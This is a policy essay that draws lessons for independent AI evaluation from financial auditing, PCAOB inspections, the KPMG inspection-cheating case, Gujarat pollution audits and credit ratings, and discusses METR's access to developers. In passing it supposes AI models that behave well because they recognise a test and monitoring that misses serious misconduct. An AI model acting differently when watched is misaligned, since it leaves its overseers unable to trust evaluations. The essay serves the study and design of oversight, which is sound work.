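The researchers' best estimate of the detection rate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines restatements with fraud exposed through auditors, since new auditors were most likely to find those failures. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 13.5% of large companies had accounts that they later restated. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 41% were misstating their accounts. The same calculation for lawsuits suggests that 10% of large companies committed securities fraud each year. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled and no court established intent to deceive.

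Both assumptions are open to doubt. Andersen's clients may have been more prone to fraud to begin with. The researchers compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were significantly more prone to it. But 16.4% of them had restatements relating to those years, compared with 13.7% of other companies. That gap could easily be due to chance. If it was real, the estimated share of misstatements that normally come to light rises from 34% to about 40%.

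The assumption that all misconduct at Andersen's former clients came out is certainly too strong. About a quarter of clients that changed firms kept the same audit partner, who moved with them and had little reason to expose old mistakes. If only 80% of the misconduct came out, the best estimate would fall from 33% to about 26%. Other companies also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which also means the true share in normal times is lower. The researchers therefore treat 33% as an upper limit.

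The estimate could also be too high. The new auditors wanted to distance themselves from Andersen, so they may have insisted on restatements over judgment calls that most auditors would have let pass. Some of the extra restatements would then reflect a stricter standard rather than hidden errors.

The estimate also rests on very few frauds exposed through auditors. The published ratio implies 14 cases at other companies and seven at former Andersen clients. With five Andersen cases instead of seven, the estimate would have been 41% rather than 29%. It has also changed between versions of the research. In a 2014 draft, Dyck and colleagues estimated that only a quarter of frauds came to light and that one large company in seven was engaged in fraud.

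Doxey and colleagues accept that some misstatements stay hidden but doubt that they are so common. They point out that results from the Enron years may not apply to other periods. They also cite a study of 6,702 cases in which the SEC wrote to a company with questions about its filings in a given year. Only 211 of these cases seem to have led to a restatement. But this is weak evidence, because a letter with questions is a much less thorough check than a new audit.

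Their stronger point is that rival methods give very different answers. They discuss a 2025 survey in which Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg asked executives anonymously about financial statement fraud at their companies. None admitted to any when asked directly. The researchers also used a list experiment, in which executives respond to a group of statements together, so nobody has to admit to a particular one. This produced an estimate of 12.4% over five years, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2% to 23.6%. Depending on how long each fraud lasted, the yearly rate could be from 2.5% to 12.4%. The top of that range matches the Andersen estimate, and the bottom is a quarter of it.

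The Andersen study provides convincing evidence that closer scrutiny exposed a lot of misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In 2004–2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The 33% figure is much less certain, and it isn't a sound basis for estimates about AI.

The method could carry over if someone re-examines a set of AI cases for reasons unrelated to the cases themselves. Anthropic's review of its old test runs came close, since another company's incident prompted it. Developers could also pick past records at random, without waiting for a scandal, and give them a much more thorough second look. Random selection would satisfy the first assumption, because the chosen records would be no worse than the rest on average. If routine monitoring had flagged serious misconduct in 2 of every 10,000 runs and the second look found it in 6,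 routine monitoring was catching at most a third of it.

### Do the measures agree?

Researchers have tried many more measures than these, including the size of the audit firm, its fees and whether its clients report suspiciously small profits. In *A review of archival auditing research*, DeFond and Zhang (2014) complained that there was little guidance on choosing among them. They also stressed that audit quality is very hard to separate from the quality of the client's own accounting, so a careful auditor with difficult clients can look worse than it is. They ranked restatements and enforcement cases among the most direct measures, but noted that both are rare.

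Later work mostly supports their view of restatements. Rajgopal and colleagues tested 14 common measures against the six most frequent allegations in the cases against auditors they studied. Restatements predicted all six, even when the researchers included every measure at once. Total accruals, which reflect the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow, predicted all six when tested alone but only one when tested with the other measures. However, restatements predict allegations partly because a restatement often attracts the attention of the SEC and lawyers.

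Confidential reviews of audit files provide a more independent check, since reviewers can fault an audit even if the accounts were right. Aobdia (2019), in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?*, compared 15 academic measures with two sets of such reviews, one by the PCAOB and one by the audit firms themselves. Only three measures were significantly associated with deficiencies in both sets of reviews.

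An earlier version of this work, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, gives more detail on the size of the effects. Aobdia used 3,997 audits that the PCAOB had reviewed between 2003 and 2012. The reviewers found serious deficiencies in 27% of them. Audits of financial statements that were restated were about 11 percentage points more likely to be deficient, a larger difference than for any other measure he reports. But all the public measures together explained only 6–15% of the variation in whether an audit was deficient, so a scorer who relied on them would know very little about how well an auditor had done a particular job.

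Some of the disagreement is about what "quality" means. In a survey by Christensen et al. (2016), investors emphasised the auditor's competence, while auditors emphasised compliance with professional standards. An audit can comply with every standard and still miss a fraud, so the two groups could grade the same audit differently without either being wrong.

Aobdia found that audits with a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may fail, were *more* likely to be deficient. This was the most awkward result, because many researchers had treated these warnings as a sign of a good auditor, one willing to deliver bad news. Part of the reason may be that failing companies often keep poor records, which makes them hard to audit. But Aobdia thinks it more likely that auditors do less work once they have issued a warning, because the warning makes them harder to sue. AI evaluators could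 protect themselves in the same way by attaching a general caution to every report, so a scorer should give credit only for warnings that name a particular fault or event.

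## Does inspecting the auditors show which ones are good?

Inspectors read the auditor's files, so they can judge an audit without waiting for the company to collapse or correct its accounts. They can also catch careless work that did no harm. But the results regulators publish are a poor guide to which audit firms are good, because inspectors mostly pick risky audits and the results depend on how strict the regulator is as well as how well the auditors worked.

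### How inspection works

American audit firms used to review one another. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created the PCAOB to inspect them instead. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years.

According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), it reviewed 64 of KPMG's audits in 2025. It picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team picked four to study particular topics, such as work KPMG had sent to offshore centres.

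Aobdia describes the inspectors as former auditors who have an average of 12 years in practice and usually spend about a week on each audit. They read the working papers and question the audit team, but cover only part of the audit, generally the most complex or risky areas. They mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it didn't, the PCAOB records a "Part I.A deficiency", named after a section of its report. Other sections cover breaches of independence rules and lesser breaches, such as poor record-keeping.

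The public report describes each deficiency but replaces the client's name with a label such as "Issuer A". The law also requires the PCAOB to withhold any criticism of a firm's quality control for 12 months, and to publish it only if the firm hasn't fixed the problem by then. The PCAOB released criticisms of one firm for this reason in March 2026 (PCAOB, 2026). The withheld sections may well be the most useful for comparing firms, since they concern a firm's general habits.

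In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and some insurers. It gives each audit one of four grades, from "good" to "significant improvements required". The FRC publishes a list of the audits it has inspected, but its *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* explains that the law keeps the individual reports confidential. An investor can therefore find out that a company's audit was inspected, but not its grade.

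### The latest results

The PCAOB published its 2025 results for the six largest US firms in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
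| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

British results have been steadier. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* covers 116 inspections, and 79% of the audits were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC each reached at least 89% for the second year running, while BDO was at 50%.

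### A deficient audit is not a wrong opinion

A deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. If an auditor never checks whether a client's stock of goods exists, inspectors can record a deficiency even if every item is in the warehouse. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and can't question the company's managers or open its books.

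Few deficiencies lead to major corrections. The NACD, an association of company directors, cites an analysis by the audit profession's own Center for Audit Quality of 4,668 inspected audits at the largest US firms between 2009 and 2022. Inspectors found 1,451 of them (31%) deficient, but 37 (0.8%) led to a "Big R" restatement. Even if all 37 were among the deficient audits, only about one deficient audit in 39 led to such a restatement.

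The NACD article overstates what inspections show when it says they confirm auditors' opinions 99% of the time. An inspector who has read only part of an audit file and hasn't seen the company's books can't confirm that the accounts were right.

The PCAOB's chair at the time called a deficiency rate of 46% across all inspected firms "unacceptably high", and Doxey and colleagues contrasted it with the low rate of restatements. Both figures can be accurate. If auditors do too little work for 46 clients out of 100, but only three of the 100 have a material error in their accounts, at most three opinions will be wrong. Investors in the poorly audited companies without errors lost nothing, but they had less protection than they thought.

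### Why the rate doesn't measure the whole firm

Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits. Of these, 200 are risky, and 20% of those are deficient. The other 800 are routine, and 5% of those are deficient, so the firm's true deficiency rate is 8%. If inspectors pick 48 of the risky audits and another 12 at random from all 1,000, they should expect to find 10 or 11 deficient audits out of 60 and publish a rate of about 18%.

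KPMG's results show a gap of this kind. Over the three years to 2025, inspectors found deficiencies in 31 of the 139 audits they had picked for risk (22%) and in five of the 47 others (11%), though the difference could be chance. The random picks alone would give a fairer estimate of the firm's overall quality, but there are too few of them. None of the 12 random picks in 2025 was deficient, which is consistent with an excellent firm but also with a true deficiency rate as high as 22%.

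In its latest round, the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms and found no significant difference in quality between these and the riskier ones. This suggests picking risky audits may distort the British figures less than expected. But the FRC inspected only 103 audits at those firms. If 20 were lower-risk, the two groups' pass rates would have had to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

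Another British comparison shows how much results depend on which audits inspectors look at, and perhaps on who is inspecting. At firms outside the largest six, the FRC found that 46% of the audits it inspected were good or needed limited improvements. Professional accountancy bodies inspect the same group of firms' audits of private companies, charities and other smaller clients, and they graded 92% of those good or generally acceptable. The FRC thinks the gap may be partly because the audits it inspects are larger and more complex.

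Firms' deficiency rates also vary too much from year to year to reflect quality alone. PwC's rate fell from 30% in 2019 to 1.9% in 2020, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB 2021 inspection reports*, and was back at 18% by 2023. EY's rose from 21.4% in 2021 to 46.3% in 2022, according to Brasseur (2024). Chance explains some of this, since a firm with a true rate of 20% and 64 inspected audits would usually have a measured rate between 10% and 30%. The mix of inspected audits also changes, and the PCAOB warns that its results aren't necessarily comparable over time or between firms.

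The figures still have some use. BDO and Grant Thornton have had much higher rates than the four largest firms for three years in a row, and the gaps are too large to be due to chance. These two firms may have more difficult clients or do worse work, but the published rates can't show which.

### Better audits or a softer inspector?

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate took that provision out. The SEC, which oversees it, then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. The PCAOB kept its legal duty to inspect audit firms and report on them.

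The PCAOB's new leaders are changing how it works. In June 2026 the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, outlined plans to revamp inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has also proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Not every change points towards leniency, since in November the board set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

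This makes the sharp fall in deficiencies hard to interpret. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone took the four largest firms' deficiency rate from 20% to 8%. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The article also notes that the four reports' dates were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. Firms have 30 days to dispute a draft report with the board and can then ask the SEC to review the final version, so some may have persuaded the board to remove findings. The article describes this explanation as speculation.

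The calculation rules out luck but not a change in which audits the inspectors picked. At KPMG, at least, the split between risky and random picks was the same in both years. There is also some evidence that audits really improved. Ho and Flook note that preliminary findings already pointed to improvement in 2025, before Logothetis took office. BDO's and Grant Thornton's results also improved, so any leniency by the PCAOB wasn't limited to the four largest firms. Better auditing probably explains part of the fall, but outsiders can't tell how much because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential.

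The PCAOB could test whether its inspectors have become more lenient by giving today's inspectors some files from 2023, without telling them the original results, and seeing whether they find far fewer deficiencies than their predecessors did. Anyone who inspects AI evaluators' work for several years will need a similar check.

### Do inspections agree with other evidence?

Aobdia found that three of 15 academic measures matched both the PCAOB's inspections and the audit firms' own: restatements, audit fees and whether a company's profit was just above zero (a sign that managers may have nudged it there). Seven others matched only one set of inspections, and five matched neither.

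In the earlier version of the study, which used only PCAOB data, Aobdia found that audits of companies with profits at or just above zero were 7 percentage points more likely to be deficient. The main results held when he adjusted for the PCAOB's preference for risky audits.

The public measures also reflect the state of the client's accounts, so their modest agreement with inspection findings doesn't show that inspections are inaccurate. But some findings may be matters of opinion. Auditors have told researchers that deficiencies often reflect differences in professional judgment, though the PCAOB denies this.

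### Does inspection improve audits?

The best evidence that inspecting auditors shows which ones are good comes from *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017). Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. Auditors of larger US companies must say whether these controls work, and must give an "adverse opinion" if they find a serious weakness. From 2010, the PCAOB told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely.

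DeFond and Lennox tested whether firms that inspectors had criticised more heavily went on to give more adverse opinions. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected every firm in the same year. In a 2015 version of the paper, which covers fiscal years 2010 to 2013, the predicted chance that a client would later receive an adverse opinion was 2.0% if its audit firm had few deficiencies (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% if the firm had many (the 90th).

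The extra adverse opinions went to clients that were misstating their accounts at the time, which suggests that the criticised firms were finding real weaknesses rather than just becoming more cautious, as rating agencies may have done after the Dodd-Frank Act. Fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, presumably because they were doing more work. The study's main weakness is that it had no uninspected group for comparison, because the PCAOB inspects every US firm that audits listed companies. It also looked only at the area that inspectors had singled out, and auditors may have neglected other work to improve it.

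Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to study the separate question of whether investors trust inspected audits more. If investors trust a company's accounts, its share price should react more strongly to surprising profits. The researchers measured how far prices moved over three days for a given gap between a company's profits and analysts' forecasts.

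Inspections began at different times for different auditors, so the researchers could compare companies whose auditors were being inspected with companies whose auditors weren't. They first compared how price reactions changed after inspections began for clients of the largest US auditors and for foreign companies listed in the US, whose auditors the PCAOB wasn't yet inspecting. Reactions became almost 20% stronger for the US auditors' clients, so a surprise that had moved a share price by 5% would now move it by nearly 6%. The PCAOB took three years to reach all the small US auditors, so the researchers also compared clients of those already inspected with clients of those still waiting. They again found stronger reactions when the auditor had been inspected.

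The second comparison is more convincing because few other new rules took effect at the same times. But the study can't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of the new penalties and auditing standards that came with them. The researchers also didn't weigh the benefits against the costs. And greater trust doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, since oversight that does little can still reassure investors.

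### KPMG and the leaked list

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it reviewed (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG made better results a priority, and in 2015 it hired a member of the PCAOB team that had been inspecting it. He brought confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted, he testified that a senior partner told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG then hired a second PCAOB inspector.

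In March 2016 a third inspector, who was still at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion, phoned the second and read out the names of 13 clients on the new list. KPMG had already issued its opinions on their accounts, but auditors had 45 days to assemble their final files. Staff at KPMG's national office went through the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes, and the audit teams revised the files. The staff told colleagues that this was a routine review.

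The scheme worked very well. KPMG had often been criticised for its checks on how much banks set aside for bad loans, but that year's inspection results contained no comments on general loan-loss allowances. The PCAOB picked out two of the audits as models of good work. After KPMG discovered the scheme in 2017 and reported it, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks instead and found deficiencies in this area in six of them.

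If inspectors would normally fault 60% of KPMG's bank audits, the chance of seven all passing is about 1 in 600. The effect of the tip-off may have been smaller, because the inspectors who reviewed the replacement banks may have known about the cheating and looked harder. But the revisions can't have made the original opinions sounder, since KPMG had already issued them.

Advance notice of an inspection is most harmful while the assessor can still change the file. KPMG now locks its files within two business days. An AI evaluator could do something similar by depositing its test records with an outsider on the day it publishes a report.

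Advance notice of an inspection can also distort the work being inspected. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams can often predict their own firm's internal inspections and concentrate their effort on the audits that inspectors will review. Financial reporting seemed to improve somewhat in the inspected years, but the inspected audits then make the firm's work look better than it usually is.

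The movement of staff between regulators and audit firms is harder to deal with. A regulator needs inspectors who understand auditing, and most of them learned it at the firms they inspect. Those firms can later offer them jobs. Few people understand frontier AI testing, so anyone who reviews AI evaluators will probably have worked for one, or for a developer, and may hope to again. Limiting who can see the list of upcoming reviews would probably do more good than banning these job moves.

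KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, and the SEC barred six people from practising before it. All six were also convicted of crimes, but courts had thrown out the convictions by March 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). Prosecutors had decided that a regulator's inspection plans weren't property under the fraud law they had used. An organisation that inspects AI evaluators should therefore write its own secrecy rules and penalties into its contracts.

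### What the files could show about an AI evaluation

Suppose two evaluators each clear 20 models and no incident follows. One tested all 20 properly, but a software fault in half of the other's tests kept the models from using the tools they needed to do anything dangerous. The two track records look identical, but an inspector who read the test transcripts could tell the evaluators apart within days.

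The files could also show what an evaluator knew. For example, METR's correspondence and notes would probably show whether OpenAI had told it about the agents' message board before METR was reassured by the company's monitoring in June 2026. An inspector could also compare an evaluator's internal findings with its public summary to see whether it had left out a serious fault, and whether the developer had asked it to. A later incident alone could not establish that. An inspector bound to secrecy could also review judgments that the public never sees, such as Transluce's findings on OpenAI's internal models.

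But an auditor's files can't show that its tests measure the right thing, even when the files are good. An inspector who reviewed Apollo's 2024 tests of GPT-4o might have found that Apollo ran all 14 tasks correctly and reported the results honestly. The files couldn't have shown how poorly tests of simple abilities predict scheming. Apollo learned that only by comparing those tests with others. And if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the transcripts may look perfect unless the model mentions that it's being tested.

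An inspector would also see only what the evaluator was allowed to keep. METR's staff at Anthropic work on company equipment, so some of their evidence may stay with Anthropic. Without Anthropic's cooperation, an inspector could read METR's records but not Anthropic's, just as the PCAOB can read an auditor's papers but not the client's books.

AI evaluation also lacks the detailed written standards that PCAOB inspectors apply. Until evaluators agree on how much evidence a conclusion needs, two competent inspectors could read the same file and disagree about whether it was deficient.

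## Does it matter who pays the assessor and who grants access?

Who pays can make a large difference, at least when the company under assessment also picks the assessor. The best evidence is a field experiment on pollution auditors in India, where a new way of hiring, paying and checking auditors cut false reports by about 80%. AI evaluators are in a different position. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see inside them. Nobody has yet measured whether depending on a company for access affects an evaluator's judgment.

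### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The rules allowed the regulator to strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate and barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 to do properly. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

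The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system that ran for two years and left the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

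Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. Their estimates imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
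| According to the independent teams | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors under the old system reported a suspicious number of narrow passes. About 37% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of independent readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at factories under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. The same firms reported more truthfully when they had less reason to please the factory and more reason to expect a check.

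Factories then polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

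The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, but there are clues about two of them. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful. Auditors who had recently had a client's readings rechecked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonuses or test the threat of rechecks separately.

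There is no similar clue about random assignment or central payment, the parts that critics of issuer-pays would most like to copy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because central payment does little if factories can still shop for a lenient auditor, and rechecks do little if leniency still wins repeat business. This is plausible, and if it is right, someone who copied only the payment rule for AI couldn't count on the same result.

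The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney days later with the same equipment. An evaluator's judgment that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe can't be checked so quickly. The old system in Gujarat was also close to outright fraud, while METR's critics don't accuse it of inventing measurements. The experiment shows that incentives can strongly affect what assessors report, but we can't infer from it how large the effect is on AI evaluators.

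### When the borrower pays for its rating

Credit rating agencies once sold subscriptions to their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the issuers of company bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

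S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from being generous, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The higher ratings weren't necessarily less accurate, because S&P could have been too harsh before, but a general correction wouldn't easily explain why only these bonds' ratings rose. Duflo and colleagues report that Strobl and Xia (2011) found something similar when they compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

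An issuer can also get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose an agency is equally likely to rate a bond too high, correctly or too low. If the issuer asks one agency and publishes its rating, a third of published ratings will be too high. If it asks three agencies and publishes only the highest rating, 70% will be too high. An AI developer that could try several evaluators privately and publish one report would gain the same advantage.

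Studies of competition between credit rating agencies seem to contradict each other. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew into a rival to Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones, which investors paid, started rating a company that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to its credit risk and more informative.

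The two newcomers probably had different effects because they had different customers. Fitch sold ratings to issuers, so issuers unhappy with Moody's could switch to it. Egan-Jones couldn't take issuers from S&P, but it could embarrass S&P by spotting trouble first. On this reading, ratings get worse when agencies compete for the approval of the issuers they rate, and better when they compete for the trust of their readers. Neither study was an experiment, and Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where credit risk was becoming harder to judge anyway.

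This matters for the proposal in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter that each developer should embed several evaluators with different views. If the developer chooses them and decides whom to invite back, they may compete to be easy to work with, as the rating agencies did after Fitch arrived. An outsider that tests publicly available models without asking the developer is more like Egan-Jones. It will see much less, but it doesn't depend on the developer inviting it back.

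Rating agencies can also skew a rating after they have done the calculations. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans or other securities. One large agency used a model to calculate how much of each deal deserved an AAA rating. The agency often approved a larger share than the model calculated, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference by the features of the deals. The deals with the biggest upward adjustments were later downgraded most severely.

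An earlier paper by Griffin and Tang, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that the agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. The gap between the two teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades. This suggests that the agency already had at least some of the better information. A scorer could record AI evaluators' measurements and risk judgments as separate entries, then check whether the judgments improve on the measurements.

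### What METR depends on

METR relies on donations, and its funders include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", for evaluations, research and engineering. It also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office.

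These rules remove the most direct form of issuer-pays, but METR still needs developers to give it access. Its Frontier Risk Report is unusually frank about how this affected the work. Each of the four companies could leave the exercise silently until it had approved any of its private information for publication. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned that they had done so only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR set a "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

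METR explained that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, but it stands by its conclusions, and there are good reasons to take that seriously. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response. It is also normal good practice to leave out claims that the evidence doesn't solidly support. But METR describes omitting *unflattering* claims of this kind. If it dropped doubtful criticisms more readily than doubtful compliments, its report would look slightly too favourable even if every sentence was true.

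Silent withdrawal could have a larger effect. Suppose five companies join an exercise like this, and one leaves after reading a damning private draft. The evaluator publishes an accurate report on the other four. Readers can't tell that a fifth company took part, and they conclude that the industry is in better shape than it is. A scorer who checked only the published claims would find nothing wrong with them.

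METR has since obtained better terms in some respects. For its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It could also freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic described its redactions, which covered most of the best evidence, as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate aim, but outsiders can't check whether each redaction served it.

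Anthropic says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic for its income. An evaluator's operational independence is less clear when it works at the company's desks and on its equipment, with access that the company granted voluntarily.

### Who funds the rest of the field

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identifies the evaluator and its funders for every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were the developers' own, which leaves roughly two per system card from anyone else. The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and in some cases a developer funds an evaluator that it relies on.

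Evaluators get their money from a small group of charities, companies and governments, and this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The data cover only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, and don't measure whether evaluators with narrow funding are less accurate. But evaluators that share funders may also share assumptions, and could then make the same mistakes at the same time. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

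A common fund could pay for evaluations, as the central pool paid the auditors in Gujarat, and make evaluators less dependent on developers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* uses the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that grew out of safety checks on steam boilers, as its model and argues for creating trusted institutions before the first disaster. A fund would help evaluators that currently take developers' money, but it would help METR less, because METR would still have to ask the same companies for access.

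### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include several of these evaluators, has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist includes questions such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

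The AI Evaluator Forum adds in its open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. A developer could still pay a flat fee under that rule. The evidence from Gujarat suggests the rule isn't enough, because an auditor paid a flat fee still wants the factory to hire it again. The letter's call for funding that continues after an unflattering report addresses this problem more directly.

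Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has written two articles criticizing the Forum, thinks its members are too close to the industry to be independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that judged oil companies. He also applies METR's test for conflicts of interest to the field, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

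People involved with the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's reply, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists ways in which an evaluator could satisfy the checklist and still have a serious conflict:

- The question about employment covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. It misses someone who has just left the developer, recently finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.
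- The standard bars control by the developer under evaluation but doesn't expressly bar control by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- The rules are too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
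- No disclosure rule can deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows a real gap in the checklist's coverage of employment. One evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer for simultaneous employment was still correctly "No". However, Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosure page. METR disclosed them even though the employment question didn't require it to, and AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such cases. The Forum could easily add a question about the past few years and about job offers. It would be harder to decide when disclosure is enough and when the person should step aside.

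The point about future access is more serious because a better checklist can't fix it. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but readers learn almost nothing from that because every evaluator hopes the same.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators permanent access and compared them to bank supervisors. Four days later, Gyges (2026) published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered "No". Gyges begins with METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

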